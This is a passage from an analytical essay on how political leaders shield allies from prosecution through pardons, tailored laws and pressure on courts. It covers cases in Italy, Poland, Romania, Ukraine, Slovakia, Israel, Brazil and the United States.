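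The case closest to the AI industry's leaders is Jensen Huang's. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use. Ya Libnan's *Trump considering pardon for Nvidea's Huang if necessary* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused him of shipping advanced chips to China in violation of export controls. Nvidia's board had briefly removed Huang amid a controversy over his relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China, then reinstated him after Trump intervened. Asked about a pardon, Trump called it "always an option" but said he didn't think it would be necessary, according to Business Standard's *Pardon for reinstated Nvidia chief Huang was 'always an option', says Trump* (2026).

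Huang says Nvidia complied with the rules, and he may never need a pardon. Still, a president publicly mentioned one for a friendly executive while Congress was investigating the executive's company. Mentioning a pardon did not end the scrutiny. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes senators from both parties questioning Huang sharply on 3 December and one Republican calling for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.

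### Poland, Hungary and Israel

A pardon granted before a final verdict may fail, as one did in Poland. Mariusz Kamiński and his deputy, Maciej Wąsik, had run the country's anti-corruption bureau. In March 2015 a court sentenced them to three years in prison for abusing their powers in a sting operation. President Duda pardoned both that November, while their appeals were pending, and they spent the next eight years in government.

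The Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that a president could pardon only people with a final conviction. In June 2023 it held the two men's pardon ineffective and sent the case back, although the captured Constitutional Tribunal sided with Duda. That December, a week after a new government took office, a Warsaw court sentenced them to two years. Police arrested them inside the presidential palace on 9 January 2024. Duda insisted that his first pardon was valid, but he granted another on 23 January, and they were released after two weeks in custody. They got the second pardon only because Duda, whose term outlasted his party's government, was still president eight years after the first.

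In Hungary, the obstacle was public anger. President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned the deputy director of a children's home convicted of pressing children to withdraw sexual abuse allegations against his boss. Novák resigned within about a week of journalists revealing the pardon in February 2024. Judit Varga also resigned from parliament because she had countersigned it as justice minister. Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, then entered politics, and his party defeated Orbán in 2026. Few business crimes would cause such outrage, but the scandal may make a ruler hesitate before pardoning an unpopular ally.

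In Israel, the power to pardon belongs to the president, Isaac Herzog. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has been on trial since 2020 for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, which he denies. In November 2025 he asked Herzog for a pardon without admitting guilt. Israel has a precedent for clemency before trial. In 1986 Herzog's father, then president, pardoned security officials over the killing of two captured bus hijackers, and the Supreme Court upheld the pardons.

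A year later Netanyahu was still waiting for a pardon. On 25 November 2026 the trial judges suggested that prosecutors consider dropping the most serious charge, but he did not withdraw his request. Herzog will not consider it until Netanyahu's lawyers open talks with the prosecution, according to IsraelInfo's *Нетаньяху не станет отзывать просьбу о помиловании*. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu's pardon may shape coalition talks, election deadlock, Isaac Herzog hints* had raised the possibility of the pardon becoming part of a coalition deal. Leaders can't confidently promise pardons to their friends if someone else decides whether to grant them.

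### How far an ally could rely on a pardon

An American president can issue a pardon more easily than he can capture a court or a prosecution service, because he doesn't need a vote in Congress or a cooperative official and can sign it in a minute. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Pardons* (2020) describes the power as largely beyond Congress's control, apart from oversight, impeachment or a constitutional amendment. Presidents also have no recognized power to cancel a predecessor's completed pardon, although in March 2025 Trump declared some of Biden's void, alleging that Biden had signed them by machine.

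However, a president can withdraw a pardon before it is complete. In December 2008 George W. Bush announced a pardon for Isaac Toussie, a property developer convicted of fraud, and withdrew it the next day after newspapers reported that Toussie's father had donated to Republicans.

The ally's main difficulty is having to act first and trust the president to pardon him afterwards. Suppose the AI executive, who faced a 28.8 per cent chance of punishment under an independent prosecution service, thinks a pardon is 80 per cent likely. His risk falls to about 5.8 per cent, which is still 16 times the risk he would face if the chief prosecutor owed his job to the ruler.

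The executive would also be in a worse position than a White House aide. The politician who received his gift can't pardon him before taking office, and may hesitate afterwards because the pardon would draw attention to how the politician won. If the politician waits until his last day in office to avoid the scandal, as Clinton did with Rich, the executive has to hope for four or eight years that nobody charges him and that he stays in the politician's favour.

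## Laws rewritten to protect officials from prosecution

A leader who controls the legislature can protect someone from prosecution by changing the law, even if he has no power to pardon. The new statute doesn't have to name the person it protects, whereas a pardon does, so journalists can ask why he got it. Italians call a statute ad personam if it is worded generally but made to benefit an identifiable person. The best-known examples helped Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's largest private television company and led its government three times between 1994 and 2011.

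### Four kinds of protective law

A legislature that wants to protect someone from prosecution can:

- Suspend criminal trials for people who hold certain offices. The trial resumes when they leave.
- Narrow or abolish the offence, so that what the defendant did is no longer a crime.
- Shorten the limitation period. In Berlusconi's time the Italian clock kept running through the trial and both appeals, so a defendant could win by dragging out the case.
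- Abolish the body that investigates, or put it under someone loyal to the government. The act is still a crime, but nobody independent pursues it.

Suspending trials helps only the office-holders. The other three kinds of law can also help a businessman who has never held office.

### Why a milder law is hard to take back

Most European countries let a defendant benefit from a milder criminal law passed after his alleged offence. In *Scoppola v Italy (No 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that if the law changes between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most favourable to the defendant. This is sensible, since it seems unfair to imprison someone for an act that his country no longer treats as a crime.

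But the rule also means that a later government can't undo a decriminalization by repealing it. Suppose a director falsified his company's accounts in 2010, a friendly parliament legalized this in 2012, and a new parliament made it a crime again in 2013. A court trying him in 2014 would generally have to acquit him because of the 2012 law, even though it was in force for only a year, and the result might have been the same if it had been in force for a day.

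The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Principle of the retroactivity of the more lenient law* (2024) compares 14 EU countries and finds this principle in all of them except Ireland. In nine, the highest criminal court must apply a milder law even if parliament passes it during the final appeal. German, Polish and Swedish legislators can make an exception by stating in the new law that earlier offences remain punishable, and Dutch courts disregard a change in what counts as a crime unless lawmakers have changed their minds about whether the conduct deserves punishment. These exceptions are unlikely to stop a ruler protecting his friends, because his legislators will leave out any such clause and say they have changed their minds.

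In American federal law, by contrast, a statute dating from 1871 provides that repealing a criminal law does not end liability for earlier offences unless the repealing law expressly says so. Congress could still protect a president's ally by repealing a law, but it would have to state openly that the repeal ended liability for past offences.

### Berlusconi's three immunity laws

In June 2003, while Prime Minister Berlusconi was on trial in Milan, accused of bribing judges, Italy's parliament passed a law suspending the trials of the president, the prime minister, the presidents of both houses and the president of the Constitutional Court. It covered any offence unconnected with their duties, including those committed before they took office. Berlusconi's lawyers said the law protected the office rather than the man. But they also argued that the Constitutional Court had no question of general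 interest to decide, because there was no other pending trial the law could apply to.

The Italian Constitutional Court, in *Sentenza 24/2004* (2004), accepted that the state may want its leaders to work undisturbed. It objected that the suspension of trials was general, automatic and of no fixed length, since a leader could prolong it by winning another term or moving to another of the five posts. A defendant who wanted to clear his name would have to resign, and anyone claiming damages from him would have to wait. The court struck the law down for violating equality and the right to go to court. The trial resumed, and that December the judges acquitted Berlusconi of one charge and ruled that the statute of limitations had expired on another. He won a full acquittal on appeal in 2007.

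Berlusconi returned to power in 2008, and within months parliament passed a second law, known as the Lodo Alfano after his justice minister, Angelino Alfano. Parliament tried to meet the court's objections by letting the defendant waive the suspension, normally barring him from using it again in a new office, and allowing people claiming damages to move to a civil court that had to give them priority. The law suspended two trials in Milan. In one, prosecutors accused Berlusconi of bribing a British lawyer, David Mills, to give false evidence. The other concerned television rights that his company Mediaset had bought, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Lodo Alfano bocciato la sentenza dopo sei mesi di polemiche* reports. The constitutional scholar Pugiotto described the law as yet another measure tailored to one man's case.

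In October 2009 the court struck down this law too, reportedly by nine votes to six. This time it held, in *Judgment 262/2009*, that a law treating some office-holders differently from other citizens in court creates a constitutional privilege, which requires a constitutional amendment rather than an ordinary statute. An amendment takes two votes in each house at least three months apart and may lead to a referendum. Berlusconi's lawyers argued that voters now effectively chose the prime minister, so he was no longer one minister among others. The judges answered that an ordinary election law could not change his constitutional position.

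The third law, passed in April 2010, extended an existing rule that judges postpone a hearing if the defendant has a good reason for being absent. It counted the prime minister's official duties as a good reason and let his own office certify that he would be busy for up to six months. For a hearing on 12 April, his lawyers submitted evidence of a trip to Washington and a certificate that ran until 21 July. In *Judgment No. 23 of 2011*, the court struck down the certificate provision and said that judges must be able to check whether each engagement really prevented him from attending. In a referendum that June, about 95 per cent of voters chose to abolish what was left of the law. Turnout was about 55 per cent, above the 50 per cent needed for a valid result.

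All three laws paused the limitation period while the trials were suspended, so they delayed Berlusconi's trials but did not end them. They did not protect Mills, who held no office. The Milan court tried him separately while Berlusconi's trial was suspended, and in February 2009 it sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

### The general reforms that ended cases

According to LSE's *This is the end of Berlusconi, right?* (2013), Berlusconi escaped many of his trials because of laws his own governments had passed. Two general reforms did much more to help him escape trial than the immunity laws did.

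The first, in 2001 and 2002, weakened the law on false accounting. The new text appears in the European Court of Justice's *Berlusconi (Law relating to undertakings)* (2005). The maximum sentence for the basic offence fell from five years to 18 months, and the maximum limitation period fell from seven and a half years to four and a half. A false statement was no longer a crime if it changed the company's pre-tax result by no more than 5 per cent or its net assets by no more than 1 per cent. False accounting that caused shareholders or creditors a financial loss was a more serious offence, but if the company was unlisted, prosecutors usually needed a complaint from one of them before they could charge it.

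Because the limit is a percentage, a company with a true profit of €200 million could deliberately misstate it by €10 million without committing a crime, though it is reasonable not to imprison directors over trivial errors.

Prosecutors had accused Berlusconi of falsifying the accounts of his holding company, Fininvest, between 1986 and 1989. Judges in Milan asked the European Court of Justice whether the new penalties were too weak to satisfy EU law. One of the court's advisers, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, thought national courts should refuse to apply a milder law that broke EU rules, according to a press release from the court (2004). In May 2005, the court instead ruled that prosecutors could not use an EU directive to make a defendant's position worse.

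JURIST's *Italian court clears Berlusconi of false accounting charges* (2005) reports that a Milan court acquitted Berlusconi that September because the reform had decriminalized what he was accused of. According to Fox News, the reform had already ended another case against him in 2002, over the transfer of a footballer, and the Milan court also cleared three executives from his companies. The executives held no office but got the same protection as the prime minister, and people with no connection to him could get it too. Another defendant in the European case, Sergio Adelchi, was a shoe manufacturer from southern Italy appealing against a conviction for false accounting.

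The second reform, in November 2005, shortened limitation periods for many offences. According to The Florentine, the government said it would make slow magistrates work faster, while the opposition accused Berlusconi of serving his own interests. The period for bribery fell from fifteen years to eight. But a transitional rule excluded cases that had already reached the appeal courts, so even Cesare Previti, a close ally who had been Berlusconi's lawyer and defence minister, could not use the shorter period to fight a charge of bribing a judge. Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2011, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected Previti's complaint in *Previti v. Italy* (2013).

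Mills's conviction lapsed because the statute of limitations had expired, and the case against Berlusconi ended the same way in February 2012. Prosecutors had asked for a five-year sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court rules that statute of limitations has passed in Berlusconi corruption trial* (2012). They dated the alleged bribe to 1999, so a fifteen-year limit would have given them until about 2014.

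The Mediaset case was the exception. JURIST's *Italy court dismisses tax fraud charges against ex-PM Berlusconi* (2007) reports that in 2007 a court dismissed the false-accounting charges as too old but let the tax-fraud charge continue. On 1 August 2013, nearly two years after Berlusconi left office, Italy's highest criminal court upheld a four-year sentence, which an amnesty cut to one, according to DW. He did community service instead of going to prison. Peirone's *May the Rule of Law be Retroactive?* (2017) notes that he also lost his seat in parliament that November because of the conviction.

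### Romania: five days in 2017

Liviu Dragnea led Romania's Social Democrats, who won the December 2016 election. He could not become prime minister because he had a suspended sentence for electoral fraud. He was also on trial, accused of getting a county agency to pay two people who worked for his party instead of the agency. He denied the accusation. Prosecutors put the damage at about 108,000 lei.

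Late on 31 January 2017 the government, led by Dragnea's colleague Sorin Grindeanu, adopted emergency ordinance 13 without a vote in parliament. Under the ordinance, abuse of office would be a crime only if it caused damage of at least 200,000 lei, about €44,000. Ministers said that the Constitutional Court had asked for a clearer definition of the offence and that the prisons were overcrowded. Both statements were true, but neither explains why the government had to make the change by decree at night.

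The change was due to take effect ten days later. Romania's constitution contains the milder-law rule, so if the ordinance had come into force even briefly, defendants could have relied on it after its repeal. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, perhaps half a million on 5 February, in the largest protests since the fall of communism in 1989. The government repealed the ordinance that day, before the new threshold took effect. In May 2019 Romania's highest court sentenced Dragnea to three and a half years in prison on the charge the ordinance would have removed.

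Later attempts to weaken corruption prosecutions were more successful. In July 2018 the president dismissed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, after the Constitutional Court ruled that he had to grant the justice minister's request to remove her. But the court struck down many of the criminal law changes that parliament passed in 2018 and 2019.

The limitation periods caused a bigger problem. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule under which an official step in a case, such as questioning the suspect, restarted the limitation period. Parliament and successive governments didn't replace the rule until May 2022. The court then ruled that nothing had restarted limitation periods in the meantime, and judges had to close many cases, including some against businesspeople. Nobody has shown that politicians delayed on purpose, but they could have replaced the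 rule at any time, and no crowds gathered to demand it.

The European Court of Justice limited the damage in 2023, in a case about tax fraud by fuel traders. Peirone explains in *Time Clash* that national courts must set aside the milder-law rule for limitation periods where it would stop them from effectively punishing fraud against the EU's finances. The ruling does not cover bribes or illegal gifts that cost the EU no money.

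### Ukraine: nine days in 2025

After the 2014 revolution, Ukraine created two agencies to pursue high-level corruption, an investigative bureau called NABU and a specialized prosecutor's office called SAPO. In June 2025 they accused a deputy prime minister close to President Volodymyr Zelensky of abuse of office, which he denied. On 21 July the security service searched the homes of NABU employees and accused some of them of links to Russia. The next day parliament added last-minute clauses to a bill about wartime disappearances. The clauses let the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, read NABU's files, give its detectives binding instructions and move its cases to other agencies. The bill passed with 263 votes, and Zelensky signed it the same day. He said the agencies needed protection from Russian influence.

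Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities in the first large demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine was relying on the EU to finance its budget and had applied to join. The European Commission's president demanded an explanation, and the EU said it would withhold €1.5 billion because Ukraine had missed other reform targets. On 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none.

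The July law was easier to reverse than a decriminalization would have been. It changed who controlled the investigations without making any offence milder, so suspects gained no permanent right to rely on it. If it had lasted longer, the prosecutor general could have closed cases or shown files to people who might warn the suspects.

The prosecutor general could have used the July law to take from NABU an investigation already under way into a private ally of Zelensky. In November 2025, after about 15 months of work on the case, NABU accused Timur Mindich, Zelensky's former business partner, of organizing a scheme that took about $100 million in kickbacks from contractors of the state nuclear company. Mindich left the country hours before detectives searched his home.

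### Slovakia: a reform that survived the protests

Robert Fico became Slovakia's prime minister for the fourth time in October 2023. A year earlier, police had accused him of organized-crime offences, which he denied, and the prosecutor general had cancelled the charges. His government proposed to close the Special Prosecutor's Office, which handled serious corruption and organized crime, and to rewrite the criminal code. The new code lowered sentences for bribery and economic crime, raised the sums at which fraud became a more serious offence, and shortened limitation periods.

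The Slovak government argued that the country's sentences were unusually harsh and that the special prosecutor, Daniel Lipšic, was biased. The claim of bias had some basis, since he was a former minister from a rival party. But parliament could have replaced him without closing his office or making bribery a lesser crime.

Tens of thousands of people demonstrated repeatedly between December 2023 and February 2024. Parliament passed the package anyway on 8 February, using a fast-track procedure. President Zuzana Čaputová, an opponent of Fico, took it to the Constitutional Court. Slovakia's constitution says that a later law applies if it is more favourable to the offender, so a ruling could affect old cases only if it came before the new code took effect. On 28 February the court suspended most of the code but let the Special Prosecutor's Office close, which it did on 20 March.

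In July the court upheld most of the package. Parliament toughened the rules on fraud against EU funds, which had been a concern for the European Commission. The new code took effect in August. A future government can create another special prosecutor, but it can't easily restore the longer limitation periods for bribes already paid.

### When courts or crowds succeed

The Italian and Slovak courts stopped few laws that applied to everyone. Judges can object to a privilege for named offices because it conflicts with equality before the law, but they can much less easily say that a parliament may not shorten a sentence or redefine a crime. In 2004 Italy's Constitutional Court declined to remove the new false-accounting thresholds, because only parliament may widen an offence. A ruler with good lawyers will therefore prefer a law that covers everyone, even if he wants to protect only one person.

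Crowds don't have this limitation, but three countries are too few to show why some protests succeed. Slovakia's failed even though they were probably larger than Ukraine's, so size alone doesn't explain the outcome. Ukraine's government needed the EU's money and goodwill during a war. Romania's government had issued a decree overnight that was easy to explain in a sentence, and the crowds grew within days. In Slovakia, Fico had attacked the special prosecutor long before the election, and his ally Peter Pellegrini won the presidency in April 2024, so Fico had little reason to think the protesters spoke for most voters.

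Protesters also need time before a law takes effect. Romanians had ten days, and the Slovak court delayed the code by suspending it. If a milder law applied as soon as it was published, protesters could protect only future cases.

### What private allies gained

Private allies gained most from the general reforms. Italy's false-accounting law cleared Berlusconi's executives, and Mills escaped prison because the limitation period expired. The immunity laws helped neither the executives nor Mills. Romania's ordinance would have done little for businesspeople, since abuse of office is mainly an offence committed by officials. Ukraine's law could have protected anyone the agencies were investigating.

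These laws mostly followed accusations against leaders or politicians close to them, and a businessman benefited only if the same change happened to cover his offence. The AI executive who secretly gave computing time to a campaign might benefit, because the politician who accepted it has the same interest in weakening the law on donations. If a European parliament legalized unpaid services to campaigns, a later one could probably not punish him for his old gift. But his company's false accounts would still be a crime unless parliament changed that law too, and a shareholder could still sue. In 2013 Italy's highest court ordered even Berlusconi's own company, Fininvest, to pay a rival, CIR, about €494 million in a civil case over a judge whom Previti had helped to bribe.

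## Courts that withstood the executive in Israel, Brazil and the United States

Italy's Constitutional Court twice struck down laws that had suspended Berlusconi's trials, and both times he went back to being a defendant. Judges in other countries have also ruled against powerful leaders, but a ruling alone is weak evidence that a court has withstood one. We can use three tests:

1. The court rules against the ruler on something he values.
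2. He complies.
3. The court keeps its powers afterwards.

Venezuela's packed supreme court failed the first test because it let pensioners and small firms win cases but left every major policy alone. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal failed the second test in 2016, when the government refused to publish its rulings. Hungary's constitutional court passed the first test by ruling against the 98 per cent tax, but it failed the third because parliament then took away most of its power to review tax laws.

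### Israel: the judges claim the last word

Benjamin Netanyahu returned to power in December 2022 with 64 of the 120 seats in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, while he was on trial for bribery. On 4 January 2023 his justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan to give the government control over the appointment of judges. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, the plan would also have stopped judges from reviewing Basic Laws and severely limited their review of ordinary laws.

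Israel has 13 Basic Laws instead of a complete constitution, and its parliament, the Knesset, can pass or amend them by the same procedure as any other law. The Knesset has a single chamber, which the governing parties control, and Israel has no states or provinces with powers of their own. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The HCJ Strikes Back* therefore calls the Supreme Court the only real check on a governing coalition.

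Israelis demonstrated against the plan every week for nine months, sometimes in the hundreds of thousands, and thousands of military reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. In March 2023 Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister for asking him to pause the plan. The main trade union federation called a general strike, and Netanyahu suspended most of the plan.

The Knesset passed one part that July, barring courts from reviewing whether decisions by the government or its ministers were reasonable. Judges had used that power in January to order Netanyahu to dismiss Aryeh Deri, a minister with convictions for tax offences, and he had obeyed.

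On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the July amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the 15 judges also held that the Court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases. According to Sharon (2024), *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*, the majority found that the amendment covered even capricious decisions and could damage the independence of law enforcement and help a government use public resources to win elections. Two of the eight judges had already retired and were close to the legal deadline for giving judgment, and without their votes the amendment would have survived by seven to six.

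Three of the dissenters thought the court could review Basic Laws but preferred to read this one narrowly, so that judges could still strike down arbitrary decisions. Two others, Noam Sohlberg and David Mintz, denied that the court had this power. Mintz thought it undemocratic for judges to have the last word.

Their objection has some merit, since no Basic Law expressly gives the court this power. The court's outgoing president, Esther Hayut, replied that without it the governing majority could rewrite the constitution whenever it liked. She suggested that the court might reconsider if the Knesset made Basic Laws much harder to change. That seems a fair offer, but the Knesset did not accept it.

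Two days later the court ruled, by six votes to five, that an amendment making it much harder to declare a prime minister unfit for office would not take effect until the next Knesset. The majority found that the Knesset had passed the amendment for Netanyahu personally, because of his trial, but they didn't strike it down.

### Israel: the government changes its target

Netanyahu's government complied with both rulings, then focused on the people in important jobs. In March 2025 it dismissed Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet security service, which was investigating some of Netanyahu's aides over alleged payments from Qatar. The Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful in May. Netanyahu called the judgment "disgraceful" and promised to appoint a successor anyway, according to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court rules firing of security agency chief ‘unlawful’*. Bar had already said he would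 leave in June, so the post became vacant despite the ruling, and Netanyahu filled it that autumn.

The attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, was harder to remove. She advises the government on the law and heads the state prosecution, so she is responsible for the case against Netanyahu. The cabinet changed the dismissal procedure so it would not have to consult an independent committee, and in August 2025 it voted to dismiss her. In December seven judges unanimously annulled both decisions. QOSHE's *High Court annuls firing of attorney general* (2025) reports that cabinet ministers urged defiance, but she stayed in her post.

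The Knesset had more success with appointments. Under the old rules, a nine-member committee of three Supreme Court judges, two bar association representatives and four politicians chose Israel's judges. An appointment to the Supreme Court needed seven votes, so both the judges and the coalition could block a candidate. A law of March 2025 replaced the bar's representatives with two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. It also allowed the two sides to agree on Supreme Court judges without any judge's vote.

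Defenders of the judicial appointments law can point out that politicians choose the highest judges in many democracies. The Knesset told the court that lower professional standards might be acceptable in exchange for greater public trust and a more diverse bench, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul* reports that the court's president, Isaac Amit, warned at a hearing in June 2026 that within 15 years politicians alone would have chosen the whole Supreme Court.

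The new rules were due to take effect only with the next Knesset, but they weakened the court before then. Levin had refused to work with Amit, and a continuing dispute over convening the old committee left judgeships vacant throughout the courts. All the Supreme Court's sitting judges attended the June hearing, but only 11 of its 15 seats were filled. Earlier that month the court had ordered Levin to cooperate with Amit on several kinds of appointment, finding that he had repeatedly tried to prevent Amit from becoming president and then to undermine his legitimacy.

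In July 2026 the Knesset voted 65 to 51 for a law that lets the cabinet reject the attorney general's legal opinions and hire its own lawyers if she won't defend its position. The law formally leaves her criminal powers unchanged. But critics worry that the cabinet could reject prosecutors' judgment of whether an official acted lawfully, which prosecutors often have to make before they can open a case, according to *The law that could let Israel’s government police itself* (Zimuky, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Zimuky also reports that during the following month the government could dismiss Attorney General Baharav-Miara without the independent committee.

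Netanyahu may not be able to use it. In the election of 27 October 2026 his bloc won only 53 seats, and his party said the vote had been "stolen", according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). His opponents have 67 seats but have not formed a government, because most of their leaders refuse to govern with the Arab parties, so Netanyahu remains as caretaker. His opponents have still begun repealing his laws. Bills to repeal the appointments law and the attorney general law passed their preliminary votes on 18 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*. The appointments bill passed another vote on 30 November, by 60 to 4, and needs two more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first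 reading*.

Israel's court clearly passes the first test. It passes the second on most of the major questions, though Levin disobeyed in a slower way by refusing to cooperate. Whether it passes the third may depend on the repeal bills, and therefore more on voters than on judges.

### Brazil: the court that investigated

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled against Jair Bolsonaro while he was still president (2019–2022). In April 2020 one of its judges, Alexandre de Moraes, blocked him from appointing a family friend, Alexandre Ramagem, to head the federal police, who were investigating people close to Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro withdrew the nomination but gave the job to a man who had worked under Ramagem. In September 2021 he told a crowd that he would no longer obey Moraes, then retreated two days later. The court therefore passes the first two tests, though the police appointment shows how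 a ruler can comply with an order and still get some of what he wanted.

Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election, and on 8 January 2023 his supporters ransacked the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential palace. In June 2023 the electoral court voted five to two to bar him from office until 2030 because he had summoned foreign ambassadors before the election and told them, without evidence, that the voting machines were unreliable.

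The criminal case took longer. Prosecutors accused Bolsonaro of planning a coup after his defeat, and the former commanders of the army and air force testified that he had discussed with them emergency measures to stay in power. On 11 September 2025 a panel of the supreme court convicted him by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He began serving the sentence that November.

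The United States tried to stop the trial. In July 2025 Trump called it a witch hunt, raised the tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent and imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. The judges continued the trial and it ended in a conviction. Trump then lifted the tariff on coffee, beef and other foods in November and the sanctions in December. The outside pressure clearly failed, although Brazil could probably resist it more easily than many countries because it is large and sells more to China than to the United States.

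Bolsonaro's allies in Congress then tried to shorten his sentence. In December 2025 the lower house voted 291 to 148, and the Senate 48 to 25, for a bill that its sponsor estimated would reduce his time in a closed prison to a little over two years. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed it on 8 January 2026. The veto was fragile because Congress can override one with an absolute majority in each house, and both houses had passed the bill with more votes than that.

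#### Did the judges go too far?

The court's methods have many critics, including some who think Bolsonaro was guilty. In March 2019 the court's president opened an inquiry into threats against the judges and false stories about them, without a request from prosecutors. He picked Moraes to run it, although a lottery would normally have assigned the case. The chief prosecutor tried to close the inquiry, but the court kept it open. In April Moraes ordered a magazine to take down an article about the court's president, then withdrew the order within days after an outcry.

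In August 2022 Moraes had police search the homes of eight businessmen over messages in a private chat group, where some of them said they would prefer a coup to Lula's return. A year later he closed the case against six of them. In 2025 he sat on the panel that tried Bolsonaro, although the alleged plotters had discussed killing Moraes. The panel also included Lula's former lawyer and his former justice minister. The dissenter, Luiz Fux, argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a president who had left office and that, if it did, all its judges should have heard the case. The court had widened its own jurisdiction over former officials only that March.

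Defenders of the court reply that nobody else would have acted. Bolsonaro had chosen a chief prosecutor, Augusto Aras, from outside the shortlist that prosecutors elect. When a Senate inquiry recommended charging Bolsonaro over his handling of the pandemic, Aras's office asked the court to close most of the resulting investigations. The full court approved the 2019 inquiry ten to one in 2020. Much of the evidence at the coup trial came from Bolsonaro's own officers.

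I think the reply justifies opening the inquiry much better than it justifies how Moraes ran it. A court that can investigate on its own initiative can bypass a prosecutor who protects the ruler, but it can also pursue its critics or spare its friends, and no higher authority can object. The court also had less need for special methods after Lula replaced Aras in 2023, since the new chief prosecutor charged Bolsonaro.

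### The United States: many losses, slower compliance

American judges have ruled against Trump on several of the policies he cares about most. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the emergency law he had used to impose tariffs on most of the world did not authorize them. He stopped collecting them, but within hours of the ruling he announced a new worldwide tariff under another law, which caps such tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. In December 2025 the court refused to let him send the National Guard into Chicago while a lawsuit continued. A week later he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

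President Trump complied less readily with court orders on deportations. In March 2025 the government sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal there. The Supreme Court told the government in April to facilitate his return. The government brought him back in June to face charges of smuggling migrants, which he denied. Also in March, the government let two planes of Venezuelan detainees continue to El Salvador after Judge James Boasberg had ordered them to turn around. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, but an appeals panel threw out his finding in August.

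The political scientist Adam Bonica found that the Trump administration lost 96 per cent of rulings in federal district courts, where lawsuits start, in May 2025. Judges appointed by Republican presidents ruled against it about 72 per cent of the time, and Democratic appointees about 80 per cent, so partisanship explains little of its record. But people who sue the government choose where to file and bring their best cases first, which inflates the loss rate.

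Compliance is harder to measure. The Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration by July 2025 and found that it had been accused of defying or evading the rulings in 57 of them, about a third. Those accusations do not prove that it did so. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and a Republican appointee, listed 96 court orders, in 74 cases, that he said the immigration agency had violated that month. Most concerned individual detainees. The administration has tended to obey orders in famous cases, but has been much less reliable when it is up to one person and a busy lawyer to notice a violation.

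#### The Supreme Court's emergency orders

The Supreme Court has often suspended lower-court orders against the administration. When a judge blocks a policy, the government can ask the justices to let it go ahead while the case continues. In 2025 they granted about four in five of the requests they decided, at least in part, and frequently gave no reasons. They let the administration lay off staff at the Education Department, cancel research grants and deport people to countries they had never lived in. In the deportation case, Justice Sotomayor objected that the government had already violated the lower court's orders and that the majority was rewarding it.

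These orders are provisional, and the government sought emergency relief in only a minority of the cases it lost, presumably the ones it expected to win. The tariff ruling also shows that a justice who sides with Trump on an emergency request may still vote against him later. But a provisional order can settle the matter in practice. For example, a government employee dismissed in July has probably found other work by the time she wins her case.

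In June 2025 the justices also ruled that a single district judge generally can't block a policy nationwide, although class actions and lawsuits by states can still have wide effects. On the third test, American judges kept their jobs and Congress didn't change their jurisdiction, but the Supreme Court took away one of the lower courts' strongest powers. It later gave the president control over regulators, except the Federal Reserve.

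The courts were most effective at protecting Trump's opponents from prosecution. After a judge dismissed the charges against James Comey and Letitia James, two grand juries refused to re-indict James. In February 2026, another grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had told soldiers in a video that they could disobey illegal orders. Grand jurors are ordinary citizens, and a president cannot appoint or dismiss them.

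### Why these courts held

The most common explanation for why these courts withstood the executive is that it lacked a supermajority, and this fits Brazil best. Bolsonaro wanted to change the constitution to require printed ballots, but in August 2021 the proposal got only 229 of the 308 votes it needed in the lower house. In the United States, Trump's party is far short of the votes to amend the Constitution. It could enlarge the Supreme Court by ordinary statute, but the president has little reason to pack a court where Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices. In Israel, Netanyahu could change a Basic Law without a supermajority, but the judges stood in his way by claiming the power to review the change.

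Federalism helped courts withstand the executive in the United States and Brazil. Illinois brought the case over troops in Chicago, and Brazil's governors successfully defended their right to impose pandemic restrictions that Bolsonaro opposed. Israel's courts withstood the executive without a federal system, so federalism can't be necessary.

Elites and crowds seem to have mattered more in Israel. Reservists, trade unionists and technology executives could all put pressure on the government quickly, and Netanyahu suspended most of the plan before any judge had ruled on it. In Brazil, the refusal of the army and air force chiefs to join a coup was decisive. American business leaders were more cautious. Small importers, including a toy company, brought the tariff case, while most large companies paying the same tariffs stayed out of it at first.

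We should be careful with all of these explanations, because we can't tell from three countries chosen for their resistant courts how often the same conditions failed elsewhere. Polish judges also resisted for years, with support from protesters and European courts, and the government still kept control of the prosecutors. Bolsonaro and Netanyahu also lost elections. A court may only need to hold out until the next election, and we don't know how long the Brazilian and Israeli courts would have lasted if these leaders had won.

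### Blocking a policy is different from punishing an ally

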